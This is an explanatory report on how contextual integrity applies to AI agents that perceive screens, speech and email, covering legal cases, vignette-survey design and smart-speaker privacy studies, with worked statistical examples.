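# What users will accept AI agents seeing, hearing and reading

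## How contextual integrity describes what an agent perceives

A sensing agent is an AI agent that takes in a screen, a room or an inbox and can act on what it finds. Some products cover only one of these, such as a meeting tool that transcribes calls, a kitchen speaker, or an assistant with access to a mail account. Others cover several, and people now link general-purpose assistants to their mail, calendars and files so that the assistant can plan and run errands with little supervision. An assistant needs this access to be useful, since it cannot find a plumber's quote in an inbox it cannot read. But the inbox also holds messages from other people, and a kitchen speaker can pick up their voices. Users therefore have to decide what an agent may perceive and on what conditions, and builders have to anticipate those decisions.

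A household assistant might see the user's laptop screen, listen through a speaker in the kitchen, and read the user's email. In one day it could come across three pieces of information that nobody addressed to it: a bank balance open beside the document the user wants edited, a diagnosis the user's sister mentions while visiting for lunch, and a friend's email saying that she and her husband are divorcing.

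Each of these goes through the same stages. Capture turns the screen, the sound or the message into data, such as a screenshot, an audio recording or the text of an email. Processing interprets the data, either on the device or on the servers of the provider, the company that runs the agent and may receive what it perceives. The agent may store the result in memory for later use. It may also use the result in an action, such as drafting a reply or booking a taxi.

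The household sees little of this. Ordinary smart speakers wait for a wake word and record what follows, as *Use Case* (Malkin, Wijesekera and colleagues, 2018) explains in considering devices that would not need one. The kitchen speaker in this example uses continuous perception, meaning that it senses without a wake word or a request for each use. It is also easy to miss where recordings end up. Amazon's Alexa saves interactions to the cloud by default, and *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone with the account password can access the requests, the background noise and whatever the device recorded when it woke by accident.

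### The theory and its five parameters

Contextual integrity is Helen Nissenbaum's theory that people keep their privacy when information flows according to the norms of the setting it comes from. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she used it to explain how surveillance in public can wrong people who are in plain view. Even *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, an article critical of the theory, describes it as a dominant theory of privacy, perhaps the dominant one, among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science.

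The unit of analysis is the information flow, a transfer of information from one party to another. Five parameters describe it:

- the sender, who passes the information on
- the recipient, who gets it
- the subject, the person the information is about, who may not be the user
- the information type, or what the information consists of (many papers call this the attribute)
- the transmission principle, the condition under which the information moves, such as consent, notice, confidentiality or deletion after use

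All five parameters need a value. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, reports that people read a description with a missing parameter in different ways. Senders and recipients are identified by role, so it matters that a recipient is a doctor. The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five, and she illustrates it with a video camera in a public place. People there can see the passers-by who see them, but they can't see whoever is watching the footage. The camera therefore makes a reciprocal flow one-way, even though, as its defenders argue, any passer-by could see the same people.

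Contextual integrity has no separate parameter for purpose. This makes it harder to describe many complaints about agents, which concern repurposing, the use of information for something other than the purpose it was collected for. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged adding a parameter for use, and Nissenbaum writes that she is increasingly persuaded. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) instead includes the purpose in the transmission principle, so that a user's chat flows to the model "to generate responses". That convention works well enough for the household.

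A norm is a shared expectation about which information flows are appropriate in a given setting. Norms can be tacit or written, may or may not have the force of law, and vary between cultures and over time. People tend to notice a norm when somebody breaks it. Nissenbaum mentions the anger a person feels when a good friend tells others the details of that person's troubled marriage.

The setting, or context, is a sphere of social life such as health care, education or the family, with its own roles, activities and aims. Nissenbaum warns against thinking of it as a place. This matters for a kitchen microphone, which may pick up family gossip, a work call and a nurse's visit in one afternoon. Malkin and colleagues ask whether a conversation can belong to two contexts at once, and whether the people in it can see its context differently. Both seem clearly possible, and knowing which room the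 sound came from will not help the software identify the context.

### Why secrecy, control and consent are not enough

Nissenbaum holds that privacy depends on whether information flows appropriately, not on whether it stays secret. If privacy were secrecy, the sister would lose some whenever she told anyone about her illness, including her own family. When Eve overhears Alice and Bob talking, whether she violates their privacy depends on whether the flow to her is appropriate. The common idea of trading privacy for convenience assumes that privacy is secrecy, since on Nissenbaum's account an appropriate flow doesn't reduce privacy.

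Not everyone who works with the theory agrees. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) summarizes a talk by Sophia Wushanley of the University of Michigan, who proposed accepting that privacy often does restrict the flow of information and that other goods can outweigh it. When a doctor reports an infection to the health authorities, Wushanley would say the patient may lose some privacy for a good cause, while Nissenbaum would say an appropriate report involves no loss. Both may well endorse the report, but a builder who shares Wushanley's view has a reason to reduce even the information flows that everybody accepts.

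The other traditional definition of privacy is control. Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* quotes the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who called privacy "the control we have over information about ourselves". This fits the bank balance, since the user can close the window, but it fits the sister badly. She is a bystander, a person whose information the agent perceives but who did not choose to use the agent, and she has no account or settings page. Contextual integrity treats control by the person the information is about as one of many possible transmission principles.

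*A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) argues that notice-and-consent falsely assumes people can understand everything relevant to the choice when they agree. Cuadra and colleagues interviewed five older adults who were becoming experienced users of voice assistants. They did not know who could access their data, and they had trouble telling the device's own functions from other companies' apps. The sample is very small, but even with the device at hand every day, these people's agreement to its terms could not have meant much.

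### The two-stage test

The theory's procedure begins with a descriptive stage, in which the analyst writes out the information flow, identifies the norms of the setting, and compares the two. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* lists three possible results. If the flow conforms to the norms, the analysis ends. If it departs from a norm, it is a breach and counts, on its face, as a violation. If no norm covers the flow, the gap is called a lacuna.

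After finding a breach or a gap in the norms, the evaluator asks whether the new flow is better than what the norms would have allowed. The evaluator looks at who gains and who loses, at general values such as autonomy and fairness, and then at the aims of the setting itself, a consideration peculiar to this theory. Nissenbaum's example is medical confidentiality. Patients who fear that their records will reach employers may lie to their doctors or stay away, and then health care fails at its job, whatever the balance of interests between patients and employers. The same reasoning can go against the patient, as when it supports passing on information about a contagious disease.

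The test favors existing norms, on the presumption that they represent a settled compromise, though some norms are unjust and people comply with others under pressure. In *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024) divide Nissenbaum's longer version of the test into five descriptive steps and four evaluative ones. They observe that studies of human-computer interaction have mostly used the descriptive steps, so researchers often stop before judging the norms. Finding that people dislike a flow therefore completes about half of the test.

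Sensing agents create many situations that established norms don't cover. In March 2026, thirty experts met in Valencia to discuss the security and privacy of agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026) reports that they disagreed about whether contextual integrity can be applied to agents. An agent works across many settings at once, and the relevant norms may be hard to identify in advance. One view was that researchers should discard the theory because there is not yet a space with well-defined norms to reason about. Others thought the underlying intuition was sound and wanted new ways to apply it. Nissenbaum had already conceded part of the point in 2019, when she wrote that an evaluator can map the flow and go straight to interests, values and aims, without comparing it to an older practice. This makes it possible to evaluate new situations, but the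 evaluator loses the default that an older practice provided, which made some cases easy to decide.

### Three perceptions written out

Here are the three Saturday perceptions as full flows, each with the flow that existed before the agent arrived.

| Parameter | Bank balance on the screen | Diagnosis at the table | Divorce in the inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The user, by leaving the window open | The sister, by speaking | The user, by connecting the mailbox |
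| Recipient | The agent, and the provider if its servers process the screenshot | The agent, and the provider if its servers process the audio | The agent, and the provider if its servers process the text |
| Subject | The user | The sister | The friend and her husband |
| Information type | Account balance | Health diagnosis | State of a marriage |
| Transmission principle | Incidental capture, to edit a document | No notice to the sister, to keep a shopping list | The user's permission only, to sort and answer mail |
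| Earlier flow | Bank to customer, in confidence | Sister to family, in confidence | Friend to friend, in confidence |

The bank balance comes closest to conforming to the norms of its context. A colleague helping with a document sees the balance in the next window and politely ignores it, and an agent that uses the screenshot for the edit and then discards it behaves much the same way. The diagnosis looks like a breach because the sister was speaking to her family, and the information now reaches a recipient she does not know about.

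The email is harder to judge. People have long let assistants open their mail, and everyone knows that spam filters scan email, but neither practice quite covers software that understands a letter and remembers it. Because existing norms leave this gap, the practice has to be evaluated by its effects. The user gains something, perhaps a reminder that the friend is still waiting for an answer. But the practice could undermine the purpose of writing to a friend, because if people come to suspect that software processes what they confide, they will confide less, much as the worried patients do. A reminder based only on the sender's name and the date would keep most of the benefit. These are interpretations of familiar norms, and it takes surveys to show how many people share them.

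Now hold four parameters still and move one.

If the laptop belongs to the user's employer and the screenshots go to the IT department, the account balance and the purpose are the same but the recipient is different, and many employees would object. If the account belongs to the user's elderly father, whose money the user manages, the permission that seemed sufficient before now comes from someone other than the subject.

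If the sister had mentioned the time of her train instead of her diagnosis, the unannounced microphone would bother fewer people. If she had known about the microphone and asked the assistant to note her next hospital appointment, the diagnosis would reach the same recipient, but at her own request. If the news of the divorce had come from the friend's lawyer in a misaddressed email, even the user should not read it, and an agent that summarized it would make things worse.

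A rule that looked only for sensitive information types would have caught the change from diagnosis to train time and missed the other four.

### Tool, recipient or channel

One view is that nobody receives the balance, the diagnosis or the news of the divorce until the agent passes them on. The agent is then a tool that extends what the user perceives, like a hearing aid. Technical work on agents often assumes this without argument. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), which describes a safeguard for agents with access to mail, calendars and notes, counts a privacy failure only when the agent discloses a sensitive fact to someone outside the set of permitted recipients. A sensible reason for drawing the line at disclosure is that there would be little point in delegating an inbox if every email the agent opened needed its own justification.

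The tool view has also had some success in court. According to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan held in *Warner v. Gilbarco* that a litigant without a lawyer had not given up legal protection for case preparation by using generative AI, because AI platforms are "tools, not persons". Google made a similar argument when plaintiffs sued over its AI for customer-service calls. It compared the product to a tape recorder, but the court sided with the plaintiffs, according to *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025).

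Unlike a tape recorder, however, the household agent can interpret the diagnosis, connect it with a hospital letter in the inbox and act on it while nobody in the family is paying attention. This is the case for treating the agent as a recipient in its own right. If it mentioned the illness to a cousin, the sister's complaint would resemble one about an indiscreet housekeeper. Cheon and colleagues list the AI model as the recipient of a chat and note that a company operates it and retains the conversation. This view is difficult to apply because Nissenbaum's norms attach to the roles of recipients such as doctors, teachers and friends, and a household agent has no settled role yet. The comparison with a housekeeper assumes that the agent has the same duty of discretion, which somebody still has to establish.

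The remaining view is about the provider rather than the agent. Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his defense strategy, and prosecutors wanted to read them. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover the reports, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect inputs and outputs, train on them and disclose data to third parties. The judge considered typing privileged information into the chat the same as sharing it with any other outsider, and he named the outsiders as "Claude and Anthropic". An analysis in the National Law Review stresses that the ruling depended heavily on those consumer terms and on the fact that no lawyer had directed the work.

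A 2026 case against Otter.ai, which sells an AI note-taker for meetings, depended on similar facts. Otter argued that it merely serves the meeting's host. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal*, the judge let the plaintiffs proceed with the theory that the company was a third-party eavesdropper because they had plausibly alleged that Otter kept the conversations and used them to develop its own models. Dinzeo's *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law* (2026) notes that the case is still at an early stage.

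The word "agent" suggests somebody who acts on the user's behalf, which makes the provider easy to forget. This was a recurring worry on the opening panel of the 2026 PrivaCI Symposium, an annual meeting on contextual integrity, where Nissenbaum, Yan Shvartzshnaider and Noah Apthorpe discussed agentic AI. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider record the concern that the word can obscure who is acting, whose interests the system serves and where the data goes, and that users may overestimate their control and overlook the company's commercial incentives.

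The court rulings settle less than they might seem to. *Heppner* and *Gilbarco* can both be right about the same chatbot because they applied different tests. *Heppner* concerned attorney-client privilege, which can be lost by telling any outsider, while the Michigan court in *Gilbarco* asked about disclosure to an adversary. Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) describes a split among judges applying California's wiretapping law. Some ask whether the AI company is merely an extension of one party to the conversation, and others ask whether it is able to use the conversation for its own purposes.

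Neither test measures what people find appropriate, but the capability question, which asks what the provider could do with what the agent perceives, is still useful to builders. If the laptop processes a screenshot itself and then deletes it, the agent can fairly be called a tool. If other members of the household can query the agent's memory, the agent is a recipient. Once the data reaches the provider's servers, the provider should be named as a recipient too.

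### Capture, retention, inference and disclosure

To ask whether the agent may "hear" the diagnosis is to run together four flows that people can judge differently.

Capture is the entry of the signal into the system. It is the hardest of the four to judge alone, because norms attach to meanings and a raw signal, which Nissenbaum calls a data primitive, has none yet. She describes a manufacturer of smart lighting and heating controls who insisted that privacy could not be designed into the product because it collected only temperature, light and motion readings. But those readings can show where people are in a building. People who object to capture are therefore often objecting to what it makes possible, and Nissenbaum accepts that this can justify tighter limits on the raw data itself.

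Retention is only loosely a flow, since at first no one new receives the information. But it widens the set of people who may receive it later, including a relative who knows the account password. Nissenbaum observes that ten people who each glance into a shopper's cart on ten occasions differ, for privacy, from one party who records it every time. A visitor who glimpses the user's bank balance will probably forget it. Jenkins and colleagues add that as an agent's memory accumulates, information becomes less connected to its original purpose, and deletion gets harder because the agent relies on that memory to do its tasks.

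Inference produces information that nobody sent. The retailer Target, for example, worked out from purchase records which customers were pregnant. Companies have tended to reason that if they hold records legitimately, they may also have whatever they can infer from them. Nissenbaum replies that being able to infer a fact does not determine who may have it, so the inferred pregnancy is a new flow that must be evaluated separately. People do seem to judge inferences separately. In a survey of 598 people that Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi presented at the symposium, respondents found it more appropriate to pass on AI outputs about a person's present than about the distant future. An agent can infer a good deal from requests alone. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of an agent that often has to read messages aloud and so learns something about the user's eyesight. The household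 agent might likewise infer the sister's illness from her emails about canceled trips and clinic parking, in which case switching off the kitchen microphone would not protect her.

Permission to read information does not include permission to disclose it to another person, service or agent. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which an agent may use to arrange a delivery but should leave out of a product-support request. *PrivacyFlow* describes three typical mistakes. Agents send the protected fact itself, or more detail than the task needs. They send it to too wide an audience, for instance in a calendar description or a group thread. They also sometimes leave the fact out but include enough context for the recipient to work it out.

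Cheon and colleagues offer a way to track such a chain. They study how AI companies report users to the police, and they divide the process into conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use. They treat each stage as a flow that needs its own justification and compare it with the original conversation, so that small changes cannot add up unnoticed. The same method applies in the kitchen. Suppose the agent has stored the diagnosis and now adds "drive to oncology, 9:30" to a calendar that the user shares with colleagues. This is a minor step from the entry already in the agent's memory, but the method compares it with what the sister told her family at lunch.

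## Measuring which information flows people accept

People may well disagree about whether an assistant should see a user's bank balance, hear their diagnosis or read about their divorce, and a vignette survey measures how much they disagree. Researchers write short descriptions of situations, vary the details systematically and ask people to judge each one, so that they can trace a change in the ratings to the detail that changed. The details to vary are the five parameters of contextual integrity.

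In *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018) turned this into a procedure that a small company could repeat. They asked 1,731 American adults about 3,840 information flows from smart home devices. The survey cost $2,800 and took less than six hours.

### From parameters to scores

The researchers first chose values for each parameter. They used eight senders, including a thermostat, a refrigerator, a security camera and a personal assistant such as the Amazon Echo; nine information types, from heart rate to audio of the owner; and eight recipients, from the owner's immediate family to government intelligence agencies. They also used twelve transmission principles, or conditions, which included purposes such as advertising, plus a version with no condition. The subject was always the device's owner.

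These values can be combined into 7,488 flows. The researchers dropped those that made no sense for the devices of the time, such as a refrigerator reporting its owner's heart rate, and kept 3,840. That was too many for one person to rate, so they divided the flows into 48 sets. Each set had one device and one type of information, such as a sleep monitor recording audio, and varied the recipient and the condition. Each respondent got one set at random and gave 82 ratings according to the paper, although 3,840 flows divided into 48 sets is 80 flows per set.

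To avoid steering the answers, the researchers called the study a "Home Technology Survey" in the recruiting notice and left out privacy. They also had respondents rate the flows without conditions before seeing any of the conditions. Five testers had already taken a draft while commenting aloud, and the researchers reworded whatever confused them. The real survey included a row with instructions to pick a particular answer, and the researchers excluded the 269 of 2,000 respondents who got it wrong.

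Ratings ran from "completely unacceptable" (-2) through neutral (0) to "completely acceptable" (2), and their average is the acceptability score. The researchers then compared scores for each pairing of recipient and condition, and for each pairing of device and information type.

### What the respondents accepted

Most flows scored below zero. The conditions made a large difference, as the scores from Apthorpe and colleagues show:

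| Condition | Lowest to highest average, depending on the recipient |
|---|---|
| The owner has given consent | 0.58 to 1.38 |
| In an emergency | -0.33 to 0.86 |
| The owner is notified | -0.82 to 0.40 |
| Stored indefinitely | -1.53 to -0.87 |
| Used for advertising | -1.51 to -1.24 |

Consent was the only condition that people rated positively with every recipient. Even government intelligence agencies, among the least welcome recipients, scored 0.58 when the owner had consented. Advertising and indefinite storage were the only conditions that scored worse than having no condition.

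The consent result is easy to overuse because the survey did not describe how the owner had consented. One respondent remarked that a customer can "consent" by ticking a box for a privacy policy without reading it. Companies often treat that as consent, but the survey tested it as a separate condition, "if its privacy policy permits it". Respondents approved when the owner had consented, while the privacy policy condition scored better than no condition but still negative with nearly every recipient. A builder whose users have only clicked through the terms will probably see acceptance closer to the privacy policy score.

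Anonymity made a statistically significant difference in fewer than 10 percent of comparisons, while consent, notice and emergencies each did so in at least 85 percent. A promise not to store the information did no better than anonymity, so builders who rely on deletion to win people over may be disappointed.

When no condition applied, other devices in the home were the only recipients with a positive score. People seem to distinguish between data that stays in the home and data that leaves it. *Privacy across the boundary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar distinction in a survey of 412 people in China about home assistants. Perceived risk rose sharply when data left the home network, and again when the provider passed it to third parties. But data sent to a hub in the next room may still leave the home if the hub forwards it to a server.

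The device and the type of information mattered less, with scores for those pairings ranging only from -0.87 to -0.23. A refrigerator reporting eating habits scored -0.35, while every other device reporting them scored between -0.73 and -0.53, which suggests that people care whether the information fits the device's purpose. The study design may have hidden larger effects, because each respondent saw only one device and one type of information and so had nothing to compare them with.

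People who owned a smart home device were slightly more accepting than people who did not. The largest gap was 0.17 points, for using information to maintain the device or develop new features. But owners were 0.14 points less accepting of indefinite storage. No condition had a positive average in one group and a negative average in the other, so surveying only existing customers would probably not have changed the main findings. It might change the findings for agents, because the difference in experience between customers and other people is much larger.

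### How much noise is in one score

With 48 sets, about 37 people answered each question. An invented example shows what a sample of that size can and can't establish. Suppose 37 people rate a household assistant that sends a summary of its owner's email to the provider. Ten choose -2, nine choose -1, five choose 0, nine choose 1 and four choose 2. The score is:

(10 × -2) + (9 × -1) + (5 × 0) + (9 × 1) + (4 × 2) = -12, and -12 / 37 = -0.32

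The standard deviation of these ratings, a measure of their spread, is about 1.40. Dividing it by the square root of 37 gives a standard error of 0.23, which estimates how much the average would vary between samples of this size. Two standard errors on either side of the average give a range of about -0.78 to 0.13. Since the range includes zero, the survey doesn't show whether people on balance reject the flow. Halving the range would take 148 respondents, and estimating the score to within 0.1 would take about 780.

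The averages in the table above are much more precise. Every respondent rated each pairing of recipient and condition once, for the device they had drawn, so a score such as the one for the manufacturer with consent averages roughly 1,731 ratings. If those ratings were spread as widely as in the example, the score would be precise to within about 0.07. The survey is therefore reliable on broad patterns but weak on any single flow, which makes it less useful to a builder who wants to know about one feature.

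An average also hides how people divide. In the example, 13 people accept the flow and 19 reject it. A group in which nearly everyone was mildly negative could have the same score but need a different product. Builders should look at the whole distribution before they choose a default.

### Paired tests and many comparisons

Apthorpe and colleagues tested whether a condition matters by comparing each person's ratings of a flow with and without the condition. This removes the differences between people who are strict about everything and people who are easygoing.

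Suppose the 37 invented respondents now rate the email summary again, this time with notice to the owner. Twelve raise their rating by one point, six raise it by two, four lower it by one, and fifteen don't change it. The average rises from -0.32 to 0.22. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which the researchers used, leaves out the fifteen and ranks the other 22 changes by size, giving tied changes the average of their ranks. The ranks of the increases add up to 219 and those of the decreases to 34. If notice made no difference, each total would be around 126.5, and a gap this wide would occur by chance about twice in a thousand times.

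That would be strong evidence from a single test, but the researchers ran 576 tests on conditions, twelve for each of the 48 sets. The usual threshold for significance is a result that chance would produce 5 percent of the time, so about 29 tests would appear to show an effect even if no condition had one. To account for this, the researchers used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of tests and gave a threshold of just under one in ten thousand. The threshold for the 336 tests on recipients was slightly looser.

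The hypothetical improvement of half a point on a five-point scale fails this stricter test, although it would interest any product team. The test produces few false alarms but misses many real effects. So when anonymity makes no significant difference in over 90 percent of comparisons, it may still help a little in many of them.

### Whether the pattern holds for AI assistants

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, showed each of 300 American ChatGPT users 30 vignettes about chatbot conversations being shared. Seven details varied at random, including the recipient, the purpose and whether the user had consented. The average appropriateness rating was 37.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. Not informing users lowered the rating by about 4 points compared with asking them in advance. Leaving identifying details in lowered it by 2 points, and not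 anonymizing the conversations lowered it by 1.4. Ratings did not detectably differ between hospitals and insurance companies as recipients, or between advertising and assessing mental health as purposes.

The two surveys' findings on anonymity are compatible, since 9,000 ratings can reveal an effect that would not show up in smaller groups. Zhang and colleagues also found that anonymization did little to reduce perceived risk, especially when third parties were involved, because people doubted that companies would anonymize the data.

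The disagreement about recipients is more serious. Tran and colleagues infer that people apply one baseline to all chatbot data and care more about safeguards than about who receives it. They could be right, but their survey included only outside organizations as recipients, and not relatives or home devices, which respondents accepted most in 2018. The 2018 survey also listed recipients one under another, which encourages people to distinguish between them, while the newer survey gave the recipient as one of seven details in a paragraph. In real life people usually encounter one flow at a time, without a list of alternatives, so the 2018 survey probably exaggerates the size of the differences. Its ranking of conditions is more trustworthy than the distances between them.

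Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues (2025) studied the closest match to a sensing agent in *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios*. They asked 504 people in the United States and 511 in Germany about a personal assistant app on a phone or on augmented-reality glasses that track the wearer's eyes. Respondents rated how comfortable they would be with the app working out something about them, such as stress, depression or a heart condition, and then sharing and storing the data. They were less comfortable when other people could see the data than when it stayed on the device, and more comfortable when the description included a benefit to them. The study found no detectable difference in comfort between the phone and the glasses.

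Storage time had no consistent effect in that survey, even though the options ran from one day to indefinitely. Indefinite storage had been near the bottom in 2018. The format may again explain the difference, since each question mentioned only one storage period. People may object to long storage mainly when something reminds them of a shorter alternative.

### What the ratings leave out

Respondents judge flows they have only read about. Many had never used a smart door lock, and "immediate family" may mean a spouse to one person and a dozen relatives to another. To make the choice more concrete, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built a website where 205 people trained an imaginary assistant, including by deciding what data it could share. Participants often gave it too much permission or too little. The exercise was closer to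 using an agent than filling in a rating scale is, but it put nobody's real data at risk.

The 2018 survey also asked only about the owner's information. Consent scored well because the person agreeing was the person the information was about. When the kitchen assistant hears the sister's diagnosis, the user's consent concerns someone else's information, and the scores of 0.58 to 1.38 don't measure how acceptable people find that. Apthorpe and colleagues suggested that later work ask about information on children, spouses, roommates and guests.

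Newer surveys have begun to fill this gap by assigning people different roles. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 169 participants take the role of sender, recipient or subject and judge messages shared by either a person or an AI agent. For each scenario, they rated nine versions of the message, which varied in detail and in how easily someone could be identified. Participants were less tolerant of identifying details when an agent shared the message. One participant accepted a friend's agent mentioning the participant's recent trauma in general terms but rejected the more detailed versions. A single question about whether agents may share traumatic experiences would not have revealed this difference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) surveyed 525 people in China about camera glasses, which also set the wearer's interests against those of people nearby. The survey varied the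 physical setting and the social relationship.

Ratings are also a poor guide to what people do. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 82 percent called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47 percent had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35 percent their finances. The same people rated their willingness to give a chatbot access to their email, in return for more personal answers, at only 16.6 out of 100. People who connect an assistant to their mailbox may be an unusual minority, or they may have decided differently once they had a task to do. Behavior isn't necessarily a better measure of what people accept, since they also go along with practices they feel unable to refuse.

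Scores may also depend on who answers. More than half of the 2018 respondents were under 35, only about 8 percent were 55 or older, and all lived in the United States. Bozkir and colleagues found that Germans were more concerned than Americans after adjusting for age, so a score from one country is weak evidence about another.

Recruitment has become harder since then. The 2018 survey used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, compared it with Prolific, a platform aimed at academic research, by running one short privacy survey on both. They flagged 83.7 percent of respondents on Mechanical Turk and 8 percent on Prolific for copying questions and pasting in outside text, pasting something for every open question, or admitting they used AI.

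The flagged respondents were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms, and less likely to support strict rules on data. Xu and Malkin can't tell whether these answers came from a language model or from careless clicking. Either way, a builder who recruited people today the way the 2018 study did could conclude that people accept much more than they do. The 2018 answers predate such chatbots.

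### A survey for a sensing agent

In the 2018 study the device was always the sender, but an agent can also be a recipient. Cuadra and colleagues report debating how to categorize a voice assistant. A practical solution is to treat the agent as the sender and list its memory as one of the recipients, so that respondents judge what it keeps separately from what it passes on.

The values below would suit the household assistant. Several of the conditions and recipients match practices that *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists among those users might want to refuse, including storage beyond the task, use in training AI models, review by the provider's staff and transfer along chains of agents.

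| Parameter | Values to test |
|---|---|
| Sender | An assistant that sees the laptop screen; one that listens in the kitchen all the time; one that reads the inbox |
| Subject | The user; someone who lives with the user; someone who visits or writes |
| Information type | A bank balance; a diagnosis; the time of a train; an illness inferred from canceled trips |
| Recipient | The assistant's memory on the device; the provider's servers; the provider's staff; other members of the household; another company's agent |
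| Transmission principle | No condition; the user agreed at setup; the user agrees each time; the subject has agreed; deleted after the task; stored indefinitely; used to train AI models |

The train time serves as a harmless comparison. The two versions of the user's agreement distinguish a click at setup from a real decision, which the 2018 wording did not do.

A survey question might read, "Your assistant listens in your kitchen all the time. It hears a visitor mention a diagnosis and sends that information to the company that runs the assistant, which deletes it after the task. How acceptable is this?" Some respondents should get the same question written from the visitor's point of view.

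These values make 1,260 combinations. A few repeat each other, such as the user's agreement and the subject's agreement when the user is the subject. Apart from these, the researcher should be more reluctant to drop flows than in 2018, because an agent can infer what it has no sensor for, and the next update may make possible a flow that now seems far-fetched.

Dividing the combinations by sender, subject and information type gives 36 sets of 35 flows. The survey needs 1,332 respondents if 37 people rate each set, or 5,328 if 148 do. Random vignettes like those Tran and colleagues used need fewer respondents, but they only estimate the average effect of each detail. Their seven details allow 10,080 different vignettes, more than the number of ratings they collected, so they could not score any particular flow. A small team would do better to write out the ten or so flows its product actually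 creates and show all of them to 400 people in random order. If the ratings varied as much as in the invented example, each score would be accurate to within about 0.14.

The answer scale should match the decision the builder has to make. A builder can't tell from a score of -0.3 what an agent should do. A second question with the answers "allow", "ask me each time" and "never" gives the builder answers to implement. It also shows whether people who rate a flow as neutral want it blocked or just want to be asked.

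For recruitment, Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and pasting, and including instructions and questions designed to detect AI use. An ordinary attention check is no longer enough. One of their open questions was "What's the shape of a red ball?" Most suspected AI users answered "sphere" or "spherical", while most others wrote "round" or "a circle". The suspected AI users were not faster, so speed does not help identify them. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk led to many useless answers, but a request not to use AI may be worth including. On Prolific, none of the 50 people who received such a request showed signs of AI use.

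The ratings have to come from people, because language models are poor at predicting them. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested nine models on the answers of 1,000 real people from five privacy surveys, including those by Tran and colleagues and Wu and colleagues. The models received details such as each person's stated attitudes to privacy and experience with AI. The best model matched 40.4 percent of the answers, even though a guess within 15 points counted as correct on the 100-point scale. Larger models and longer reasoning barely helped. A model may still be useful for finding confusing questions in a draft, as the five testers did in 2018.

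## What users accept from smart speakers and smart TVs

Smart speakers and smart TVs already do part of what a sensing agent does. A speaker listens for commands, and a TV can log what people watch. Some TVs can also hear and see the room. Researchers have questioned people about both devices, but much of this work predates assistants that can follow a whole conversation.

### Who may receive what a speaker hears

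A smart speaker sends what it hears after its wake word to the provider's servers, where software interprets the request. The provider may then pass the request to a skill, a voice app that another company often runs on its own servers. Alexa had more than 100,000 third-party skills by the time Abdi, Zhan and colleagues surveyed 1,738 people for *Privacy Norms for Smart Home Personal Assistants* (2021), asking who should receive which information. About half of those surveyed used a voice assistant.

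The researchers chose 15 information types, including email content, bank account details, diagnosis results, voice recordings and weather updates. They wrote eight scenarios for each type, 120 in all. Two of the eight covered people who might get the information from the assistant, such as partners, parents, neighbors and visitors, and only one of those two stated a purpose.

Five scenarios each stated a purpose and named one organization: the assistant's provider, a skill that needed the information for its function, a skill that didn't, an advertising agency or a law enforcement agency. Respondents rated each of these flows under six conditions:

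- no condition
- the user is notified
- the data is anonymous
- the data is kept confidential
- the data is stored only as long as the purpose requires
- the user can review or delete the data

The eighth scenario listed all five organizations and gave neither a purpose nor a condition.

Each respondent answered 24 scenarios chosen at random. This produced 292,478 ratings, or several hundred for each flow, so the results for single flows are much more precise than in the 2018 survey by Apthorpe and colleagues, which had about 37 ratings per flow. But the assistant was always sending information about its user, so this survey doesn't show what people think about a visitor's diagnosis either.

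### From coefficients to odds

Respondents answered on a five-point scale, but Abdi and colleagues wanted to know whether a flow was acceptable or a violation, so they removed the neutral answers and sorted the rest into "acceptable" and "unacceptable". They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each detail changes the odds of acceptance (the number of acceptances for every rejection) while the other details stay the same. The results describe only people who gave a non-neutral answer, so a flow that left most people indifferent could look as divisive as one that split them evenly between those who accepted it and those who rejected it.

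The regression gives each value a coefficient relative to a reference value. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the coefficient, written exp, turns it into a ratio of odds. For organizations the reference was law enforcement. A skill that needed the information had a coefficient of 0.304 and an advertising agency had one of -1.765, so the ratio between them is exp(0.304 + 1.765) = exp(2.069), or about 7.9. The other comparisons work the same way:

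| More acceptable | Less acceptable | Calculation | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | Visitor | exp(3.250) | 26 |
| Close friend | Visitor | exp(1.541) | 4.7 |
| Skill that needs the information | Advertising agency | exp(0.304 + 1.765) | 7.9 |
| Skill that needs the information | Skill that doesn't | exp(0.304 + 1.308) | 5.0 |
| Weather updates, to a person | Email content, to a person | exp(2.703) | 15 |
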